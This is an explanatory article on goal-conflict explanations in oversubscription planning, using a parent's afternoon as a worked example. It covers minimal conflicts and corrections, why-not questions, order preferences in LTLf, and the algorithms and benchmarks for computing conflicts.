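# Goal-conflict explanations: showing users which goals an AI system cannot satisfy together

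## What does it mean to explain a choice by its goal conflicts?

A goal-conflict explanation answers a user's question about a plan by naming the goals that would have to be dropped if another goal were added. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to work out what to do and in what order. Such a program starts from a model of the initial situation, the available actions, what each action changes and costs, and what the user wants. A plan is a sequence of actions that the system proposes to carry out. A solver is a program that finds a plan or establishes that none exists.

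Suppose a parent has five free hours and wants to do four things: take the children to their match (three hours), cook dinner (two), shop (one) and visit grandmother (two). Together these would take eight hours. Planning researchers separate hard goals, which every plan must meet, from soft goals, which the user wants but may give up. All four goals here are soft. This is an example of oversubscription, which means that no plan can meet all the soft goals within the available time, money or other resources. Suppose the system proposes the match and cooking, which take all five hours.

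The standard way to choose among the plans that fit is to give each goal a utility, a number for how much the user values it, and let the solver look for the plan with the highest total. If the match is worth 5, cooking 3, and shopping and grandmother 2 each, then match plus cooking scores 8, and no other plan that fits scores higher. If the match is worth only 3, the best plan leaves it out and achieves the other three goals, which total 7, compared with 6 for match plus cooking. The solver can easily compute these totals, but the parent has to supply the utilities.

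The example is a simplified version of Parent's Afternoon, a planning task that Eifler, Brandao and colleagues built for a study with laypeople in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). In the original, the parent must also account for opening times and the car's capacity. An earlier write-up, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, lists the 13 plan properties, or yes-or-no features of a plan, that the parent may care about. For example, shopping comes before sports, and grandmother and a friend never share the car. The 13 properties produce 25 separate minimal conflicts, too many for most people to remember. The simplified example has only four goals and fixed durations, so anyone can check the sums.

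### Two answers to "why not also shop?"

The parent asks why the proposal does not include shopping. This is a why-not question, in which the user names a goal that the plan does not meet and asks why.

One possible reply is a single-plan rationale, which gives reasons for the plan the system chose. The system might say that the children have been looking forward to the match, the family needs dinner, and the two together use up the afternoon. Even if all of this is true, the parent learns only why the plan is sensible and that it has no room left. The parent still cannot tell whether a different plan would have had room for shopping, or what the family would have had to give up for it.

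A goal-conflict explanation would be that shopping rules out doing both the match and cooking. The three together take six hours, and only five are available. This is true of every possible plan. The parent can infer that dropping either the match or cooking would leave enough time for the rest. The explanation leaves that choice to the parent and gives no reason to think either option is a good one.

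In planning research, a rationale is often causal. An action belongs in the plan because it brings about something that a later action or a goal requires. For example, the plan includes the drive to the sports ground because the match takes place there. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) surveys this work, along with a method that falls somewhere between the two replies above. In this method, the system makes a second plan that includes the missing goal, then explains the first plan by comparing the two.

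Comparing the new plan with the original can mislead. Suppose the solver, told to include shopping, returns a plan with shopping, cooking and the visit to grandmother. This plan drops the match and adds the visit. The parent might well conclude that shopping rules out the match, although dropping the cooking instead would have worked just as well, and the visit is irrelevant to the question. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, raised this objection and proposed reporting only what all plans containing the requested goal have in common. In the afternoon example, the whole answer would be that every plan with shopping lacks the match or cooking.

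### Why users seldom know their priorities in advance

Goal-conflict explanations matter mainly because users can't specify correct utilities at the start. If they could, the solver would return the best plan, and the parent would have little reason to ask about the others.

The planning field's best-known case against that assumption comes from the Mars Exploration Rover mission. During its first year, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith 2012), written at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists wanted the rover in different places taking different measurements. Some measurements needed conflicting conditions, since an ordinary image needs good light, while an infrared spectrometer has to be cold and in the dark. Energy, data storage and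 transmission windows were also limited, so this was an oversubscription problem. Smith's larger point was that the scientists did not begin with a clear idea of what was achievable, what their goals should be, or how much one goal was worth against another. They found out by proposing options and examining them, and the planning software was used only after the goals were fixed.

Psychologists had reached a similar view of ordinary choices much earlier. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic summarized two decades of behavioral research as showing that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, instead of reporting preferences they already hold. Part of the evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two ways that should be equivalent. If that happens with utilities, the numbers collected before planning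 may partly reflect how someone phrased the questions.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, such as neckline and material, and participants could answer or first request examples or a technical explanation. All of them requested help on at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. An interface that offers help will draw some requests for it, so these requests are only limited evidence that everyone needed help. The experiment also involved choosing a single product, whose features do not compete for the same limited time.

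Travel is closer to planning proper. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travelers and nine professional travel agents, and found that constraints and preferences emerged and changed during planning. The human agents looked for ambiguities and helped clients negotiate between competing wishes. The AI tools the travelers tried tended to produce an itinerary too soon and rarely helped resolve conflicts. The sessions took place in the summer of 2024, so they are poor evidence about current tools, but the findings about how people plan should be less dated.

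Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how much an unstated priority can hurt a planner's results in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026). They built travel requests that each left out one trade-off the user would have accepted. For example, a traveler might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but be happy with 3.3 if meals averaged under $30. A language-model planner delivered an acceptable plan in 12% of cases when given the request as written, and in 55% when the missing trade-off was added. In a second set of tasks, about shopping, the gain was much smaller, from 26% to 38%.

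Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of finding the missing trade-off, using the same model and number of user responses. An agent that could only ask about preferences ended with a revised request that allowed about 10% (by a weighted count) of the plans the user would have accepted. An agent that showed plans outside the request, and revised it after each reaction, reached 44%. The users were simulated, but 20 human participants who judged a sample of the choices mostly agreed with them. The researchers kept only requests with a trade-off worth finding, so the gain is larger than it would be for requests in general. The simulated users also had fixed but hidden preferences, so the experiment tested only the discovery of preferences, not their construction in Slovic's sense.

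### Propose, question, revise

Smith proposed letting the scientists use the planner while they were still deciding what they wanted. The planner proposes a plan, the scientists say what should stay and what should change, and the planner produces a new one. For example, they might ask it to keep activities A, B and C but do A before 4 pm. Smith thought that asking the scientists directly about their preferences would annoy them and achieve little, partly because they might not be aware of some of those preferences. People reacting to a concrete plan tend to pick out the parts they like or dislike.

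For this to work, the planner has to answer questions, and Smith noted that some are far harder than others. "Why is activity A in the plan?" is relatively easy because the plan's causal structure contains the answer, but "Why wasn't goal G chosen?" is hard because it concerns something that did not happen. Smith suggested running the planner again with the missing item required and comparing the results, the method Eifler and colleagues later criticized.

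Eifler turns the proposal into a procedure. The user picks some soft goals to enforce, which the solver must treat as hard in the next plan. The solver returns a plan that meets them or reports that none exists. The user may then ask about goals the plan misses, and picks again. The procedure does not use utilities, because it assumes that the user finds them hard to specify or has not formed them yet, so the solver does not try to meet goals the user did not enforce. A parent who enforces only the match may get a plan with nothing else in it, and the answer to "why not cook as well?" is then that cooking fits too.

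After learning that shopping excludes doing both the match and cooking, the parent might enforce the match and shopping. The new plan takes four hours, which leaves one spare. That isn't enough to see grandmother, because the visit takes two hours, and adding it would mean giving up the match or the shopping. By now the parent may have noticed that the match is in every conflict. With the match in the plan there is room for exactly one other goal, and without it all three others fit. Some parents will go to the match anyway, while others will find that they care about it less than they thought once they see what it rules out. Eifler and colleagues describe this sort of change of mind, writing that users may re-evaluate a property that first seemed important once it turns out to exclude many others.

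Conflict information reaches users in three main forms:

- Dependencies between plan properties are rules that hold across all possible plans, such as "any plan with the match and shopping leaves out grandmother", and a system can display them together as an overview.
- Answers to why-not questions pick out the conflicts that bear on one goal the user has asked about, given the plan in front of them.
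- Infeasibility certificates are proofs, checkable without trusting the solver, that a set of requirements cannot hold together; for the match, cooking and shopping, the sum 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 is enough.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of explanation in this setting as helping people settle their preferences faster. This is a claim about people, so no property of a solver can establish it. The central question is whether users steer a system to a plan they value more when they see the conflicts than when they get a rationale for the plan it chose. A comparison with users who get no explanation would not settle this, since a good rationale might help just as much as seeing the conflicts. The results of Zhang and colleagues do not settle it either, because they compared showing plans with asking questions, and none of their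 fixed strategies involved telling the user which wishes cannot be satisfied together.

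## How is a goal conflict defined?

Simple arithmetic is enough to find the conflicts in the afternoon example, but not in most planning tasks, which also involve travel, opening times or a car with limited seats. The definition that Eifler and colleagues proposed in 2020 covers these tasks too. It depends only on whether any plan achieves a given set of goals.

In this framework, a sequence of actions counts as a plan if each action is possible when its turn comes, the total cost stays within a given limit, and all hard goals are met at the end. A plan does not have to meet any soft goals. In the parent's case, the cost is time and there are no hard goals, so doing nothing all afternoon also counts as a plan.

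### Rules that hold for every plan

A plan property can be a single goal, such as shopping, or a combination, such as "the match but not cooking". One property entails a second if every plan that has the first also has the second.

This entailment depends on which plans exist, unlike ordinary logical entailment. No plan lets a parent shop, cook and go to the match in five hours, although the three goals are logically compatible. In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a delivery truck has 13 units of fuel. If it delivers the first of three packages, it cannot deliver both of the others. With 16 units it can, so the entailment no longer holds.

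A goal exclusion is an entailment that every plan achieving all the goals in a set A misses at least one goal in a set B. The parent's answer about shopping has this form, with shopping as A and the match and cooking as B. It means that a plan that includes shopping must miss the match or cooking, but not necessarily both. If A is impossible by itself, the exclusion holds for any B, even an empty one.

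Exclusions express what a plan has to leave out, but they can also express what it has to include if the user lists a negative property as a goal. Eifler gives the example of a Mars rover whose operators would rather not take two images in a row, because that can overheat the camera. If "never two images in a row" is on the list and conflicts with photographing the crater, the explanation is that photographing the crater requires taking two images in a row. A drawback that nobody has listed cannot appear in any explanation.

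### Minimal conflicts

Many exclusions are true but weaker than they could be. For example, "A plan with the match and cooking misses shopping or the visit" is correct, but such a plan can't include shopping anyway, so mentioning the visit only makes the exclusion less clear. Eifler and colleagues keep an exclusion only if removing any goal from either side would make it false. An exclusion with fewer goals in A applies to more plans, and one with fewer goals in B is more specific about what those plans miss.

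A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan achieves together, although every smaller subset has a plan that achieves it. The paper's main proposition is that these strongest exclusions are exactly the ways of splitting a minimal conflict into two parts.

1. An exclusion from A to B holds exactly when no plan achieves all the goals of A and B together. If such a plan existed, it would achieve A without missing anything in B. So only the combined set matters, and not which side a goal is on.
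2. If the combined set is not minimal, some goal can go and the rest is still unachievable. Removing that goal from its side gives a stronger exclusion, so the original was not among the strongest. If the combined set is minimal, removing any goal leaves an achievable set, and the shortened exclusion is false.

The second step works only if A and B have no goal in common. Suppose A is {match, cooking} and B is {cooking, shopping}. The combined set is a minimal conflict, but cooking could be dropped from A without changing the combined set, so the exclusion is not one of the strongest. The 2020 definition allowed this overlap. Eifler's thesis rules it out and also requires A to contain at least one goal.

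For the afternoon, all six pairs of goals fit into five hours. Of the four possible triples, only cooking, shopping and the visit fit. The other three triples are the minimal conflicts:

- {match, cooking, shopping}, which takes six hours
- {match, cooking, visit}, which takes seven
- {match, shopping, visit}, which takes six

All four goals together are also unachievable, but that set contains smaller conflicts and so is not minimal.

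Each conflict of three goals stands for seven exclusions. From {match, cooking, shopping} the parent can infer three exclusions with one goal on the left, such as "shopping excludes doing both the match and cooking", and three with two goals on the left, such as "the match and cooking exclude shopping". The seventh is that all three goals together are impossible. The three minimal conflicts therefore replace 21 exclusions. In general, a minimal conflict of n goals stands for 2ⁿ − 1 exclusions.

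Every conflict here is due to durations, but the definition does not require this. In Fouilhé and colleagues' running example, a version of the same afternoon, the match and cooking both take place in the evening, so these two goals form a minimal conflict by themselves. More free time earlier in the day would not help.

A list of minimal conflicts can still contain redundancy. For example, suppose a rover must visit the ice to photograph it, and both are soft goals. If visiting the ice conflicts with a third goal, then photographing it does too. Both pairs can be minimal conflicts, although the second follows from the first, because checking for minimality only involves comparing sets of goals, not working out whether achieving one goal requires achieving another.

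A more serious problem arises if the solver examines only some of the plans. If it looked only at plans that include the match, two hours would remain, so cooking and shopping would appear to exclude each other, although a parent who skips the match can do both. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, accept this kind of error to find conflicts faster. They consider only plans close to those that a learned policy (a rule for choosing the next action) would produce. They prove that, if the full set of goals is unachievable, every conflict found this way is part of a real minimal conflict, as cooking and shopping are part of {match, cooking, shopping}. The approximation therefore errs by leaving goals out of conflicts, which makes the remaining goals look harder to achieve together than they are. In a small example with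 four goals, following the policy exactly makes two of the goals look impossible by themselves, although each is achievable and conflicts only with other goals.

### One question or the whole picture

Eifler and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which answer one question, from global explanations, which give an overview of all the dependencies.

For a local explanation, the solver treats the requested goals as hard and looks for minimal conflicts among the rest. If the parent asks about shopping, four hours remain for the other goals. That is not long enough for both the match and cooking, or for both the match and the visit. The local explanation is that shopping excludes the pairs {match, cooking} and {match, visit}.

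A fully general global explanation would show how every property relates to every other. Twelve combinations of goals are achievable in the afternoon: no goals, four single goals, six pairs, and the three goals other than the match. Each selection from these twelve corresponds to a different property, so only four goals produce 2¹² = 4,096 properties. Eifler and colleagues doubted that a user could process such an explanation, so their global explanation contains only the strongest exclusions, which a system can present as the list of minimal conflicts.

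Even the list of minimal conflicts can be long in a simple situation. With twenty errands of one hour each and ten free hours, every choice of eleven errands is a minimal conflict, and there are 167,960 of them. The user could learn the same thing from "only ten will fit". Eifler and colleagues found a small case of this in the card game Freecell, where any three of the four suits formed a minimal conflict. They noted that telling the user that only two suits can be finished would be more compact, but left detecting such patterns automatically to future work.

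Later versions of the framework make local answers shorter by mentioning only goals that the current plan achieves. A parent looking at a plan with the match and cooking would hear about {match, cooking} but not {match, visit}, because the visit was not in the plan. Eifler considers the objection that users might also want to know which missing goals would have to stay out, but rejects it, arguing that this would not answer the question and that users can include any other goal they care about when they ask. This seems reasonable for a single question, but it can cause problems over several rounds. The parent may give up cooking for shopping in the hope of adding the visit later, and find out only then that the visit does not fit.

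### From conflicts to corrections

Knowing the conflicts does not immediately tell the parent what to drop. Leaving out shopping resolves two of them, but the match, cooking and the visit still take seven hours. A minimal correction is a set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, where removing only part of the set would not be enough. The afternoon has four:

- {match}, which leaves cooking, shopping and the visit
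- {cooking, shopping}, which leaves the match and the visit
- {cooking, visit}, which leaves the match and shopping
- {shopping, visit}, which leaves the match and cooking

A correction is minimal if dropping only some of its goals would not be enough, so one minimal correction can contain more goals than another. Dropping cooking and shopping is minimal because dropping just one of them would not work, even though dropping the match alone would. A parent who cares most about the match will prefer one of the corrections with two goals.

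The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a hitting set. In the example, the match is in all three conflicts, so {match} is a minimal correction. Without the match, the conflicts reduce to {cooking, shopping}, {cooking, visit} and {shopping, visit}. No single goal is in all three pairs, but any two of cooking, shopping and visit hit them all, so each pair is also a minimal correction.

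This works in general. If dropping some goals makes the rest achievable, the dropped goals must include a member of every minimal conflict. Otherwise, a plan for the remaining goals would achieve an entire conflict, which no plan can do. Conversely, suppose the dropped goals include a member of every minimal conflict. If the remaining goals were still unachievable together, we could keep removing goals one at a time while the set stayed unachievable. This would leave a minimal conflict containing none of the dropped goals, which contradicts the assumption. The sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and the minimal sets of each kind are also the same.

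Conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal corrections. In the example, any set that hits all four corrections must contain the match, because {match} is itself a correction, and at least two of the other three goals. The smallest such sets are the three conflicts.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis. In Reiter's work, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how a device behaves, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain that behaviour. The proof needs a finite set of requirements, and every subset of an achievable set must also be achievable. It does not depend on anything specific to devices or plans. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language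 Claim Sets* (2026) uses essentially the same two-way argument for deleting statements from a contradictory text. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) describes how researchers in logic and constraint programming have used the duality to list conflicts.

A single goal can be a minimal conflict if no plan achieves it. Every correction must then include that goal. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with four requirements. The fourth is impossible by itself, and the first three cannot all be met together. Each of the three minimal corrections consists of the fourth requirement and one of the others.

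### Six questions a user can ask

The original framework answered why-not questions. Fouilhé and colleagues interviewed future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and collected six types of question. Two arise when the user has enforced goals that no plan can meet together, and the other four are about goals that an existing plan misses. Minimal conflicts or minimal corrections are enough to answer all six.

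The table applies them to the afternoon. For the first two questions, the parent has enforced the match, cooking, and shopping. For the others, the current plan covers the match and cooking, and the parent asks about shopping.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there no plan? | Minimal conflicts among the enforced goals | The match, cooking and shopping do not fit together |
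| How can I make a plan possible? | Minimal corrections of the enforced goals | Drop the match, cooking or shopping |
| Why is shopping not in the plan? | Conflicts between shopping and the plan's goals | It conflicts with doing both the match and cooking |
| What if I enforce shopping? | The same conflicts | You can no longer do both the match and cooking |
| Can I go shopping? | The same conflicts, reduced to yes or no | No |
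| How can I go shopping? | Minimal corrections that keep shopping | Drop the match or cooking |

The formulas for the last four questions use three sets. Let Q be the goals in the question, T the listed goals that the plan achieves, and F those it misses. The why-not, what-if and can questions share one formula:

minimal sets among { C ∖ Q : C is a minimal conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q }

The system takes the minimal conflicts that involve only the plan's goals and the requested ones, and removes the requested goals from each. If one of the resulting sets contains another, the system keeps only the smaller one. When shopping is the requested goal, the only qualifying conflict is {match, cooking, shopping}, so removing shopping leaves {match, cooking}.

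The formula for the how question starts from corrections:

minimal sets among { R ∖ F : R is a minimal correction and R ∩ Q = ∅ }

Here the system takes the corrections that do not drop a requested goal and removes from them any goals the plan already misses. Two corrections, {match} and {cooking, visit}, keep shopping. The visit is already missing from the plan, so the second correction becomes {cooking}. The answer is to drop either the match or cooking.

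Asking about several goals at once can give a different answer from asking about each separately. If the parent asks only for shopping, they must give up either the match or cooking, and the same is true if they ask only for the visit. If they ask for both, all three minimal conflicts qualify. Removing shopping and the visit from these leaves {match, cooking} twice and {match} once, and only {match} is minimal. {match} is also the only correction that keeps both the visit and shopping. The parent must therefore give up the match to do both, and giving up cooking instead would not help, though the two separate answers might well have led them to expect that it would.

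These sets are easy to misread because their meaning depends on the question. In answer to a why-not question, {match, cooking} means that the two goals cannot both stay. In answer to a how question, the same set means that both have to go. The empty cases also have opposite meanings. If a why-not question yields no sets at all, the requested goals fit into the plan without any loss. If it yields the empty set, the requested goals conflict among themselves, and dropping other goals will not help. For a how question, the empty set means that nothing has to go, and no sets at all means that the request is impossible. An interface has to express these cases in ordinary sentences without mixing them up.

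The answer to the "can" question leaves out more than the answers to the other questions. Shopping is possible in a five-hour afternoon, but the answer is "no" because the formula requires keeping every goal that the parent's current plan already meets. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this reading because the human planners who supplied sample answers never considered giving up a goal that the plan already met. This reading may well match how people talk at work, but a user who takes "no" literally could abandon a goal that was worth giving up another goal for.

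When users ask about several goals at once, the answer also omits whether each goal would cause a conflict by itself. In one of Eifler's rover examples, the plan includes an image of the ice, and the researchers ask why it includes neither a soil sample nor an X-ray image of the rock. The answer is that the ice image would have to be dropped. Either rock measurement alone conflicts with the ice image, but the researchers would have to ask about each one separately to learn this.

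### Preferences about order

So far, every goal has been something that is true or false at the end of the plan. A parent's goal of shopping before the match cannot be expressed this way, because the afternoon ends with the shopping done and the match over whichever comes first.

*Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) handles such preferences with linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a situation changes from step to step. The standard version describes processes that go on forever, but plans end, so the paper uses LTLf, a variant for finite sequences. An LTLf formula is true or false of the whole series of situations that a plan passes through.

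The operator needed for ordering is "until". The formula "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. "Shopping before the match" becomes:

(not match) until shopping

Here "shopping" and "match" mean that the activity is complete. If the parent shops first, shopping is complete after the first step, and the match was not complete at any earlier step, so the formula is true. If the match comes first, it is complete before the shopping is, so the formula is false.

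The formula also requires the parent to go shopping at some point. A parent who means only "if we go to the match, we should shop first" needs a weaker form of "until", which is also true if the match never takes place. This choice can change which goals conflict. If the parent had only four free hours, cooking and the visit would fill them. The stronger preference would then conflict with that pair, because it requires another hour for shopping, but the weaker one would not.

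Eifler and colleagues turn each formula into an ordinary goal so that they can reuse the earlier definitions. They construct an automaton, a simple machine that reads the situations one by one and ends in an accepting state if the formula is true. They then add the automaton to the planning task, along with a new fact that holds at the end if the automaton has accepted. That fact becomes a soft goal like any other. Eifler's thesis requires this translation to preserve the original plans and the soft goals they achieve, since otherwise it could create conflicts that the original task did not have.

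Adding the stronger form of "shopping before the match" to the five-hour afternoon produces two more minimal conflicts: the new preference, the match and cooking; and the new preference, the match and the visit. Each combination would take six hours, because the preference includes the shopping. If the current plan is the match followed by shopping, and the parent asks why shopping does not come first, no conflict explains the order. The order can change without dropping any goal, and the solver happened to return this one. If the shop opened only after the match, the preference and the match would be a minimal conflict by themselves.

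In a delivery example from the same paper, the user asks why one package does not arrive before another. The answer is that either the truck would have to load the first package more than once, or a particular truck would have to use a road the user wanted it to avoid. All three preferences are about how the trucks make the deliveries, while the deliveries themselves are hard goals.

### When the outcome is uncertain

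All these definitions assume that a plan either has a property or lacks it. But when actions can have several outcomes, the same course of action may meet a goal on one occasion and miss it on another. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) adds thresholds so that each property is again either true or false. A property might be that the probability of avoiding a thunderstorm is at least 0.7, or that the expected travel time is at most five units.

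One example is a small flight-planning problem in which the wind can push the aircraft off course. The policy that is best at avoiding the storm does so with a probability of about 0.78, but avoids heavy traffic with a probability of only 0.168. Another policy slightly lowers the probability of avoiding the storm, to 0.752, and more than doubles that of avoiding heavy traffic, to 0.36. Whether the two properties conflict therefore depends on the thresholds the user sets. A conflict now counts as minimal only if dropping any property would resolve it and replacing any property with a less demanding one from the user's list would also resolve it.

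## How are the conflicts computed, and at what cost?

A crude way to find every minimal conflict is to have a program test every possible set of goals. For each set, a solver looks for a plan that achieves all the goals in it, and the program keeps the failing sets whose smaller subsets all succeed. Four goals give 16 sets to test, but twenty give more than a million, and each test is itself a planning problem. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to run fewer tests and to reduce the computation each test needs.

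### Removing goals and adding them

Testing whether one set of goals is achievable can settle the question for many other sets, because every subset of an achievable set is also achievable, and every larger set that contains an unachievable set is also unachievable. Eifler and colleagues used this in two search methods in the 2020 paper that introduced the framework.

Systematic weakening starts with all the goals and removes them one at a time. If the solver finds no plan for a set, the search moves on to every set with one goal fewer. If it finds a plan, the search goes no further down from there. In the afternoon example, the parent has five hours for the match (three hours), cooking (two), shopping (one) and the visit (two):

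1. All four goals take eight hours, so the solver finds no plan. This is one call.
2. The search tries the four sets of three goals. Only cooking, shopping and the visit fit. This takes four calls.
3. The three failing triples contain all six pairs between them, and every pair fits. This takes six calls.

The search takes 11 calls to establish that the three failing triples are the minimal conflicts. Three of these calls are unnecessary, because cooking, shopping and the visit fit together, so any two of them must fit as well. A search that skips subsets of a solvable set needs only 8 calls.

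Systematic strengthening works in the opposite direction. It starts with no goals, adds them one at a time, and continues only from sets that have a plan. In the example, it tests the empty set, the four single goals, the six pairs and the four triples. It can skip the full set because that set contains a failing triple, so it makes 15 calls.

Weakening must test every unachievable set, plus the achievable sets to which no further goal can be added. Strengthening must test every achievable set, plus the minimal conflicts. Weakening therefore needs fewer calls than strengthening when most of the goals fit together, and more when hardly any do. If the parent had only two free hours, strengthening would take 8 calls and weakening 15.

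The time per call matters as well as the number of calls. Eifler points out that finding a plan is often easier than proving that none exists. This favors strengthening, because more of its calls concern achievable sets of goals. With an ordinary planner, Eifler found that the time per call was up to ten times lower for strengthening than for weakening.

In the worst case, the work for both methods grows exponentially with the number of goals, because each additional goal doubles the number of sets. Skipping sets reduces the work, but weakening would still make 616,666 calls in the earlier example of twenty one-hour errands and ten free hours. Any method that lists every conflict in that example would have to list 167,960 of them. Less free time does not always mean more conflicts. With no free time, there are only twenty, because each errand is a conflict by itself. With 19 free hours, the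 only conflict is the full set of errands.

Answering a single question takes less computation than finding all the conflicts, because the solver searches only among the goals that are not in the question. If a question is about five of twenty goals, the solver has 32,768 sets of goals to search instead of about a million. Eifler and colleagues tested random questions about one to five goals and found that both the computing time and the number of conflicts fell as the questions included more goals. For questions about five goals, the average answer contained fewer than seven conflicts in all but three of the 37 planning domains. However, the user has to wait for each answer, whereas a system that has computed all the conflicts in advance can reply at once.

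### Sharing work between the tests

All these solver calls concern the same starting situation and the same actions. Only the goals differ, so much of the work is repetition.

The 2020 paper reduced this repetition by reusing dead ends, which are situations from which the goals cannot all be achieved. When the solver reaches one, it can work out a general reason, such as "less than three hours remain and the match has not started", and use it to recognize other dead ends. If strengthening adds a goal, everything the solver has learned remains valid, because an extra goal cannot make a dead end solvable. If weakening removes a goal, the solver can keep only the dead ends that did not depend on that goal.

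In a second paper from the same year, Eifler and colleagues introduced two methods that avoid most of the repetition. In one of them, symbolic search, the program first computes every situation reachable within the cost limit and stores them all in a binary decision diagram, a compressed chart of yes-or-no questions. Branches that continue in the same way share their remaining questions, so a small diagram can represent an enormous number of situations. To test a set of goals, the program then only checks whether any stored situation satisfies all of them. It still goes through the sets by strengthening or weakening them, but no longer plans from scratch each time.

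The other method, which Eifler calls branch and bound, searches the reachable situations once and records the largest sets of goals achieved so far. It saves time by abandoning situations that cannot lead to anything new. Suppose the record already contains cooking, shopping and the visit, and the search reaches a point where the parent has cooked and shopped. Two hours remain, which is too short for the match. The parent can at most add the visit, and that combination is already recorded, so the search goes no further from that point. If the parent has only been to the match, two hours also remain, but there is still time for any one of the other goals. The search continues because it might find a new combination.

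To decide this quickly, the program estimates the cost of reaching each goal separately. These estimates must never be too high, because the program could then discard a situation that leads to a new combination and report a conflict that does not exist. Estimates that are too low only waste time.

When the search ends, the record for the afternoon contains four sets of goals. One consists of cooking, shopping and the visit, and each of the other three pairs the match with one of those goals. The goals missing from each set form a minimal correction, and the program derives the conflicts from these corrections using the hitting-set relation. This step can also take exponential time.

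### What the benchmarks showed

Eifler and colleagues tested the methods from their first 2020 paper on 1,517 tasks from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The tasks covered 45 domains, including elevators, satellites and card games. The goals in each original task can all be achieved together, so they limited plan cost to 25%, 50% or 75% of the cost of the lowest-cost known plan. Each run had 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory. They compared their methods with a 2019 oversubscription planner, which looks for one best set of goals instead of all the conflicts.

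The table gives the number of tasks each method completed. The last two rows are from the second 2020 paper, which used the same tasks.

| Method | 25% limit | 50% limit | 75% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversubscription planner, one best set | 1,088 | 828 | 705 |
| Strengthening, better of two versions | 1,026 | 714 | 580 |
| Symbolic search | 1,152 | 866 | 729 |
| Branch and bound | 1,189 | 917 | 745 |

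The original method found all the conflicts in about two thirds of the tasks under the tightest limit, but only 38% under the loosest. Reusing dead ends helped when the limit was tight, raising the total for weakening from 846 to 1,005, but slightly reduced the totals for both search directions under the loosest limit. The later methods did better than the oversubscription planner at every limit, even though they were solving a harder problem.

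The number of conflicts per task ranged from one to 3,060. The tasks with only one included those based on a farming game, which have a single goal. In the task with 3,060, a robot carries balls between rooms.

Eifler's 2025 thesis largely supersedes these results. It repeats the comparison on 1,443 tasks, with improved estimates for branch and bound and a stronger oversubscription planner from 2021. The best branch-and-bound versions completed 1,116, 880 and 719 tasks under the three limits, compared with 1,059, 828 and 748 for the planner. In practice, finding every conflict is about as hard as finding one best plan, at least for tasks of this size. Both benchmarks exclude tasks with 32 or more goals.

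The thesis also tested the prediction about search direction, using symbolic search. Strengthening completed more tasks than weakening under the 25% limit (1,083 against 956) and the 50% limit (836 against 806), while weakening completed slightly more under the 75% limit (717 against 710). Eifler recommends testing sets of goals for up to about 15 goals, and branch and bound for more.

Most of the lists were short. Among tasks solvable under all three limits, half had fewer than six or seven conflicts, depending on the limit. But more than a hundred tasks at each limit had over 100 conflicts, and one had 74,613.

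### The cost of preferences about order

Preferences such as "shopping before the match" make the computation harder because each one adds an automaton to the planning task, giving the solver more to track.

Some preferences don't need an automaton. Whether a truck uses a certain road, for example, depends only on which actions are in the plan, not on their order. The system can set a marker when the truck takes the road and check it after the plan ends. Eifler calls such preferences action-set goals. In the thesis, strengthening with symbolic search completed 3,107 of 4,155 tasks with this encoding, and 2,941 with the same goals encoded as automata. Computing the reachable situations took up to ten times longer with automata, and up to a hundred times longer in one domain.

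When the tasks also included preferences that really were about order, up to 15 per task on top of the ordinary goals, the same method completed 2,695 of 4,322 tasks. It did better on Parent's Afternoon, the task behind the running example, completing 701 of 847. The second 2020 paper used larger tasks and reported reasonable performance with up to about four or five preferences about order. With eight or more, its symbolic search failed on nearly every task in three of the four domains.

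These numbers seem adequate for planning a family afternoon or solving a small delivery problem, but less so for a factory schedule, where users may have dozens of preferences about how the work proceeds.

### Looking only near a learned policy

In 2024, Eifler and colleagues gave up exactness to handle larger tasks. They considered only plans close to those of a learned policy that assigns a probability to each possible next action, so the conflicts they found may be missing some goals.

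They tried two definitions of "close". One counts how many times a plan departs from the policy's most probable action, so a radius of two allows up to two departures. The other compares each action's probability with that of the most probable action at that step. If the policy gives the match a probability of 0.5, shopping 0.45 and cooking 0.05, a plan within a radius of 0.1 can start with the match or shopping but not with cooking. This second definition works badly if the policy nearly always puts almost all the probability on one action, because the search finds no alternatives until the radius is very large. It also works badly if the policy nearly always spreads probability evenly, because even a small radius allows almost any action.

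The answers to users need a qualification, so "shopping excludes doing both the match and cooking" should become "to shop, the parent would have to give up the match or cooking, or depart further from the policy". Users who doubt a conflict can increase the radius and wait longer for a more accurate answer.

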